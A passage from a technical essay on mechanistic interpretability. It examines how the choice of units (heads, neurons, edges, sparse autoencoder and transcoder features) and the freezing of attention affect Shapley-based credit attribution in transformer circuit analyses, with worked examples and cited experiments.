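With EAP-IG, nodes and neurons score the same on the patching test, but nodes do better by 0.11 on the circuit-only test. Switching tests changes the scores much more, by 0.65 for nodes and 0.76 for neurons. Each result comes from one random seed, so the 0.11 difference could be normal variation between runs.

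Node-level and neuron-level results differ because the cutoff applies to different units. At node level, the circuit includes or excludes a whole head, whereas at neuron level it can include a head's strongest coordinates without the rest. Merging coordinates into heads doesn't explain the difference. The EAP formula multiplies each coordinate's change by its gradient and adds up the products, so a head's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores.

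Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, each with 32 heads and 8,192 hidden MLP neurons. The total of 1,179,648 "neurons" matches exactly if every head counts as 2,048 units, one for each residual-stream coordinate it writes to. But a head computes only 64 independent numbers before it projects them onto the residual stream. On this count, about 89% of the "neurons" are coordinates of head outputs, many of them redundant. Splitting a head into these coordinates doesn't affect its total under EAP, but it could change the credits a lot in a Shapley calculation.

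### Edges and paths

An edge is one term in the sum that a component reads from the residual stream. To switch off the edge from head A to head B, the experimenter changes A's output only in B's input, so all other components still receive A's original output.

In GPT-2 small, each layer adds 13 terms to the stream, one from each of its 12 heads and one from its MLP. A head in layer ℓ, counting from zero, therefore has 1 + 13ℓ incoming edges, including one from the original input. The heads, the MLPs and the output have 11,611 incoming edges in total.

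Pythia-160m, a model from another family, also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but its graph has 11,467 edges, 144 fewer than GPT-2's less detailed graph. Those edges are missing because Pythia's MLPs run in parallel with the heads in their own layer and don't read from them. GPT-2's larger count of 32,491 comes only from drawing the same wiring in more detail.

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. If we ignore the MLPs and consider one token position, a path through GPT-2 small can either skip a layer or pass through one of its 12 heads. That gives 13 choices in each of 12 layers:

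$$13^{12}\approx 2.3\times 10^{13}$$

Including the MLPs doubles the choices in each layer and gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths. Counting queries, keys and values separately raises this to about 2.7 × 10²². Heads also read from earlier positions, which adds many more paths.

There appears to be no published run of Shapley Flow, the recursive Shapley value or DAG-SHAP on the internal graph of a trained transformer. For Shapley Flow, the number of paths is probably enough to explain this. Its depth-first search follows every path in each run, so one run on the smallest count above would take about nine months at a million paths a second. The recursive value instead has to play nested games, and games at later nodes require replaying the games above them. In GPT-2 small, the input node alone has 157 outgoing edges. DAG-SHAP would give every head and MLP zero credit, as it does any hidden unit.

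An analyst could run Shapley Flow on a coarser graph. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers is one node that a path can enter or skip, there are only 4,096 paths. But a layer's score might not equal the sum of its heads' scores from a run that treats the heads separately.

Estimating ordinary Shapley values for edges is also computationally feasible. One random order of GPT-2's 11,611 edges takes about one forward pass per edge, which is fewer passes than one full order of the filters in Inception-v3 takes. This method would credit edges but ignore their direction when choosing orders.

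### One list of edges, two tests

An analyst can be more specific with edges than with heads, but only if the test uses the same units as the claim. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can change when the units differ.

Their main task was copying. A Pythia model receives five random words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. In each of five models, they found three circuits per condition, each from newly drawn words, for a total of 75.

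The search method ACDC tests one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's message with the message from a corrupted prompt, and if the model's output changes by less than a threshold, it removes the edge and continues with the smaller circuit. The resulting circuits kept about 31% of the edges in the smallest model tested and 2.8% in the largest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the circuits in two ways. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean messages. In source-level evaluation, if at least one of a component's outgoing edges is selected, all of them carry clean messages. Accuracy for the same circuit was up to 85 percentage points higher in source-level evaluation.

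The graph helps explain the size of the gap. In Pythia-1.4b, a first-layer head has 392 outgoing edges. If ACDC selects one of them, source-level evaluation switches on all 392. The two tests measure v for different coalitions, so both results can be accurate. But a high source-level score supports a claim about a set of components, not about the particular edges ACDC selected.

### Unstable edges and stable behavior

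In the 85-point gap, the selected edges stay fixed and only the test changes. Repeated searches give a different comparison, in which the grain and the test stay fixed and the selected edges change. The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, meaning the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one:

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands |
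|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band share less than 40% of their combined edges. The overlap between circuits from different bands is only 0.019 lower. An analyst who searched rare and common words separately would find very different circuits, and might conclude that the model processes the two kinds of words differently.

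The functional tests don't support that conclusion. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one band to the edges that appeared in every condition, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect the difference in small transformers trained to use two different rules, so it can detect real specialization. It couldn't detect specialization by token position or by features inside a component, because it didn't treat either as a separate unit.

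Redundancy may explain why the edges change while the behavior doesn't. Suppose either of two edges can carry a signal. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. A small change in the data or the testing order can reverse the choice. An exact Shapley calculation would avoid this instability by giving each edge 1/2, but the credits would still depend on how many equivalent edges the analyst counted.

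Some alternative circuits do not come from noise. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 for a second IOI circuit while penalizing any edge in the first. It reports two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96. Two random selections of edges of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit gives the right answer on every test example when all edges outside it are set to zero.

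These circuits aren't simple backups for each other. Switching off the first circuit lowers accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain in place. Either both circuits need some of the 96 shared edges, or other edges interfere with the second circuit when they are on. If other edges interfere, v falls as more players join, and an edge that is useful in a small circuit could have a low or even negative Shapley value in the full graph.

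There is no direct evidence yet that using coarser units makes results more stable. Seth and colleagues repeated EAP-IG on different samples at node level in six models and found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92, higher than most of the edge overlaps above. But they kept 70% of the nodes, and two random selections of that size overlap by 0.54, while two random selections of 2.8% of Pythia-1.4b's edges overlap by only about 0.01. The node and edge results also come from different methods and tasks, and Seth and colleagues didn't repeat the neuron-level search with other seeds.

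The ranking of the methods can also reverse. In Seth and colleagues' node-level patching test on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 1.00 and ACDC 0.21. They attribute ACDC's low score to having to convert its list of edges into a fixed number of nodes. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' edge-level test, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the larger models' accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so its top few percent of edges may not connect the input to the output. These experiments differ in model, task and circuit size as well as in whether the units are nodes or edges, so they don't show which method is better at finding the important parts of a network.

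## Directions, learned features and frozen attention

Heads, neurons and edges correspond to something in a network's code. An analyst can also describe a layer by directions, each of which combines several neurons, and there are infinitely many ways to choose them. Much recent work uses directions learned by a second network and traces how they influence one another while holding the model's attention weights fixed. Using learned directions and fixing the attention weights both change the Shapley credit.

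### Rotating a layer

Take a layer with two neurons, whose activations a and b are both 0 at the reference. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

$$p=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad q=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

| Activation (a, b) | Output | a | b | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the output equals (p + q)/√2 and both coordinates are 1/√2, so each contributes 1/2. In the second row, the neurons form an AND, but q is 0 both on this input and at the reference, so p alone produces the output. Rotating the axes therefore changes the number of units that get credit from one to two in the first row, and from two to one in the second.

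If the output is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, the credit of an axis u of length 1 is

$$\phi_u=(w\cdot u)(h\cdot u)$$

With two neurons, an analyst can rotate the axes to give one of them any credit from ½(w·h − |w||h|) to ½(w·h + |w||h|). For the activation (1, 1) and the output a, the range is −0.21 to 1.21, although the two credits always add up to 1. The same formula holds for integrated gradients, with w replaced by the average gradient along the path, so their stability under grouping doesn't prevent this.

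An analyst can also point one axis along the activation being explained. If the reference is zero, all the other coordinates are then 0, so this axis gets all the credit whatever the rest of the network does. Finding a direction that gets all the credit on one input is therefore not evidence about the network. The result is more informative if the same direction gets all the credit on many inputs, as p does for ReLU(a + b − 1), which depends only on p.

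### What could favor one set of axes

The usual argument for using neurons as units is that non-linearities act on each one separately. Rotating an MLP's hidden activations before a function such as ReLU would therefore change what the network computes. The residual stream isn't tied to its axes in this way. In a model like Llama, an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get the same outputs. Researchers call axes privileged if the architecture encourages features to line up with them.

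In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They needed about a hundredth as many units with the MLPs' hidden activations as with the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, which some earlier work had also called neurons. They suspect this is because only the hidden activations have privileged axes.

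But a non-linearity can also favor other directions. If a and b are the outputs of two ReLUs, those ReLUs favor the neuron axes. If the next step computes ReLU(a + b − 1), its output depends only on p. The architecture then supports both sets of axes, and the analyst still has to choose between them.

Another possible criterion is sparsity, which favors axes on which only a few coordinates are active for any one input. Researchers expect such directions to exist because a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions (superposition). Sparsity is a useful criterion only if the axes stay the same across many inputs, because any single activation has just one active coordinate when an axis points along it.

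Interventions can show whether a direction matters, but one intervention can't determine which axes are best. In the second row of the table, setting either a or p to 0 turns the output off, and both results are correct. A harder test is whether removing a direction has the effect you would expect from its label, without much other damage.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran a test of this kind on a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person reviewed the learned features the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, its accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The features were evidently good units for this repair, whether or not they are the network's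 "true" units.

### Learned features and their errors

The features in that experiment came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Most f_i are 0 on any one input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x has dimensions, so switching to features isn't a rotation. The directions overlap, and training produces one of many possible sets.

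A transcoder also has sparse features, but it approximates a computation instead of reconstructing a vector. It learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*).

Neither is exact, and an analyst who uses features as players has to decide what to do with the error. Suppose that an activation h is 1, that one feature reconstructs 0.8 of it, and that the output is 5·ReLU(h − 0.8), which is 1. This made-up example has three possible scorings:

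| Treatment of the error | Feature | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player like any other | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| On in every coalition | 1 | – | 1 |
| Left out | 0 | – | 0 |

The error is only 4% of the activation's squared size, but the output depends on it as much as on the feature. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a vector well and still miss much of what matters downstream. Marks and colleagues found that the errors accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance.

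Researchers have used all three treatments. Marks and colleagues make each error a node in the graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes the error on the clean prompt and holds it fixed, which keeps the model's output exact but prevents the error from receiving credit. Any effect the error could have alone is then included in v(∅), which changes the total to be divided. Zhao and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders and analyze the modified model without the errors.

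Making the error a player is the most informative option because its credit shows how much the features leave unexplained. But the error is an unusual player, since one node stands for a whole vector at one token position. Splitting that node into parts could change the features' credit as well as the error's, according to the merging rule.

### Neurons against features

Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They ranked the units with integrated gradients, kept the highest-ranking ones, and set the rest to their means. Fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret.

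The feature circuits had some advantage because they can include error nodes, each of which counts as one unit however much information it carries. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such nodes with neurons isn't fair, and they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, more than removing those of the MLPs and attention layers did.

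Arora and colleagues argue that most of the gap between neurons and SAE features came from two other choices. The first was which activations counted as neurons. Marks and colleagues used the term for any coordinate of a vector inside the model, including the MLP outputs that later produced such large circuits in Llama. Switching to the MLPs' hidden activations closed much of the gap.

Arora and colleagues also changed the scoring method, replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which computes gradients on a simplified model where some non-linear factors stay at their observed values. About 200 MLP neurons then recovered nearly all of the performance, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. They tested the circuits on the original model, so this result doesn't depend on whether RelP divides credit correctly.

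Arora and colleagues' results weaken the claim that features are inherently a sparser description than neurons, at least for this task. They don't show that the neurons are as easy to interpret as the features.

Using features also changes the number of players. Gemma-2-2B has a total of 234 attention heads and MLPs, and 239,616 MLP neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between about 10,700 and 31,100 SAE features per example had different activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The other features are null players in that comparison, so a Shapley calculation over the features whose activations differed would have about as many players as the one Ghorbani and Zou ran on Inception-v3.

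### Shapley values for features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP, a widely used set of Shapley-based methods, to 32,768 SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They describe the study as the first systematic one of its kind. The data were movie reviews labeled positive or negative. The players were the features, and the value function was the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a review's sentiment from the features, rather than the output of GPT-2 itself.

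They then steered GPT-2 by increasing the features' activations, and measured how far this shifted the model's output toward "wonderful" or "awful". The table shows how well each score's ranking of 116 features matched the measured effects. Size ignores the sign of the effect, while direction includes it.

| Score | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
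| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Only four correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests: the two between SHAP and size, the one between integrated gradients and size, and the correlation of 0.41. On the neural-network probe, three attribution methods, including SHAP, had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that they identify causes, which seems right.

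The results are weaker evidence against Shapley values themselves, because the probe and the rest of GPT-2 are different networks, even though both read from layer 7. A feature that helps the probe recognize a positive review may have little effect on GPT-2's choice of the next word. A test of Shapley credit for GPT-2's behavior would have to use GPT-2's output as the value function.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, a feature whose activation had changed outranked an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, close to chance. The reference value probably explains much of the difference. A sparse feature is usually near zero, so when a deletion switches it off, its activation is roughly at the reference value and it gets almost no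 credit.

### Freezing attention

When features are the players, an analyst can also draw the arrows between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Each prompt gets its own local replacement model, which has features in place of MLP neurons and error nodes that make up the difference. Attention weights and normalization scaling factors are fixed at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the replacement exactly matches the original model's output.

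The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times a fixed weight, and the edges into t add up to its input before the non-linearity. These edges have no joint effects, so a Shapley calculation of that input would give each edge the same credit in every order.

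That is the main reason for freezing attention. It makes the interactions between features linear, which Ameisen and colleagues say makes attribution well defined. It also separates what the model does given where it attends from why it attends there. Their graphs cover only the first.

An example with a single head shows what frozen attention leaves out. Suppose the head's output is an attention weight times a value. Between the reference and the explained prompt, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 0.2 to 1.6.

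| Calculation | Weight | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, from the reference prompt | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Weight frozen at 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight frozen at 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley, both starting from 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Weight frozen at 0.8, value starting from 0 | – | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The first two rows follow from the dividends. The change in the weight has a dividend of 0.6, the change in the value has 0.2, and the two together have 0.6. Shapley splits the joint 0.6 equally between the two changes. Freezing the weight at 0.8 removes the weight's own 0.6 from the total and gives all of the joint 0.6 to the value.

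Freezing the weight removes one of the arrows that cross the explanation boundary, so the remaining credit accounts for a smaller change. In the second row, the omission is at least visible, because the total is lower by 0.6.

Attribution graphs work like the last row, because they have no reference prompt and multiply each activation by a fixed weight. The credits then add up to the whole output, so you can't tell from the total that attention is missing. The value gets 1.6, which is twice the Shapley credit it would get if both factors started from 0.

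Inside an MLP, RelP halves the gradient wherever two quantities multiply, so each factor gets half the credit, as it would under Shapley if both started from zero. In an attention head, RelP freezes the attention weight and gives all the credit to the value. Arora and colleagues still found small, accurate circuits, so this difference may not matter much for ranking MLP neurons on a grammar task. It would matter more for explaining why a head attended to the subject.

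### How much the graphs miss

Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that "Sally" features on the earlier token led to this answer. But it doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. When Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

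Transcoder features also reconstruct the original model's activations imperfectly. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model on features alone, without error nodes or frozen attention, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

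An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing credit back through the graph stops there. In the network, however, the error is a fixed function of the input. In the example with the feature and the error, if h is a copy of an input x, then x should get credit of 1. Tracing gives x only the feature's 1/2, and the other 1/2 stays at the error node.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to errors. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The score accounts for errors but not for frozen attention, so a graph could score 1 and still leave out the reason for the model's answer.

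The two transcoders also produce different graphs. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoder's graph shows a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer one uses only features in the first layer. If the output requires the whole chain and one other unit, shortening the chain to one feature raises that unit's Shapley value from 1/8 to 1/2. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may hide steps the model takes, such as Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other.

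The size of the dictionary also changes the units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues also group related features by hand into supernodes to make the graphs readable. Grouping is safe for the direct inputs to a feature, because they add up, but it could change other features' Shapley credit for the model's output.

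They checked the graphs by changing features in the original model. For pairs of features, the graphs' influence scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect that removing one feature had on the other. But the local replacement model's predictions became less accurate over several layers, especially when predicting the size of an effect.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected their published cases from those successes.

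Incomplete graphs can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues built graphs for individual reasoning steps in a Llama model and trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from the shape of their graphs. On arithmetic, it ranked a wrong step above a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. They also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing single transcoder features. The classifier needs only a consistent difference between the graphs of correct and wrong steps, so its success doesn't show that the credits are complete.

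### Putting queries and keys back

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of what freezing leaves out. Before a head turns its scores into weights, each score is a product of the residual stream at the receiving position and the stream at the position it attends to. If an SAE writes both as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

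$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j} f_i\,f_j\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j+\text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Here i is a feature on the query side, j is a feature on the key side, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. If the features on the two sides are separate players that start from zero, each term is the dividend of its pair of features. A Shapley calculation for the score would split each term equally between the two features, and a group of features treated as one player would get the sum of their individual credits.

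In the Aunt Sally example, features on the final "Aunt" interact with features on "Sally" that stand for names of aunts or uncles. Removing those features from the key side of a chosen 3% to 10% of heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Other heads partly compensated. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions, which fits the Hydra effect that McGrath and colleagues had observed.

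Another case shows that a graph with frozen attention can be misleading. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features leading to the answer receive strong input from broadly similar features on the word "banana". The heads that carry this input differ, with one group attending to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads.

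These results recover the reasons for attention, but don't produce a single division of credit. Kamath and colleagues calculate an edge by multiplying by the observed attention weight, so the value side gets all the credit for that edge. The QK attributions for the score are in a separate list. A combined Shapley calculation is possible in principle. In the example where the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, suppose the rise needs both a new query and a new key. With query, key and value as players, the query and key get 0.5 each and the value gets 0.4. The value got 0.5 when the weight was one player, and the difference follows from the merging rule.

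Converting scores to weights also creates joint effects that the list of pairs doesn't show. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and two pairs of features each add 2.77 to the score of the same position. The first pair raises that position's weight from 0.2 to 0.8, but the second raises it only from 0.8 to 0.98. The pairs also compete with whatever raises the other position's score. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at every position, but still have to look for important competition by hand.

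Choosing the axes is a problem here too. In a standard attention head, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged, so a single query coordinate has no fixed meaning. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match, and uses these to explain high attention scores.

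To restore attention while keeping the number of paths through heads manageable, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses at most one attention layer, but the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. In the multiple-choice example, they found that heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. But when they tried to trace how the model had computed those features from the question, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.
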